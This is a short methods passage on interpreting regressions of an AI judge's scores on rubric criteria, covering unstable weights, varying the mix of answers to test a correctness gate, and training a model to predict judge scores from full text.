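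Individual weights can be unstable or odd even when a regression predicts well. Bang and colleagues' regression for product reviews assigned 79% of the total weight to length and negative weights to expertise and specific detail. They attribute this to the small judge's tendency to score near the middle of the scale. Overlap between criteria could also contribute, since longer reviews often contain more detail. Comparing the predictions of two fits is therefore safer than comparing their individual weights.

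Deliberately changing the mix of answers is more informative than resampling alone. In a weighted sum, the capped grader's style weight depended on the share of wrong answers. A formula with the correct gate would give the same weights, apart from noise, whatever that share was, as long as each sample contained all four kinds of answer. If the weights still change a lot after the gate is added, the formula is probably missing another interaction or a curved effect.

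To check whether the formula is the problem, an analyst can also train a language model to predict the judge's scores from the full text, as Spangher and colleagues did for human preferences. If that model predicts the scores much better than the most flexible combination of criterion scores, the judge is probably responding to something outside the listed criteria, and adding more interactions between those criteria is unlikely to help.
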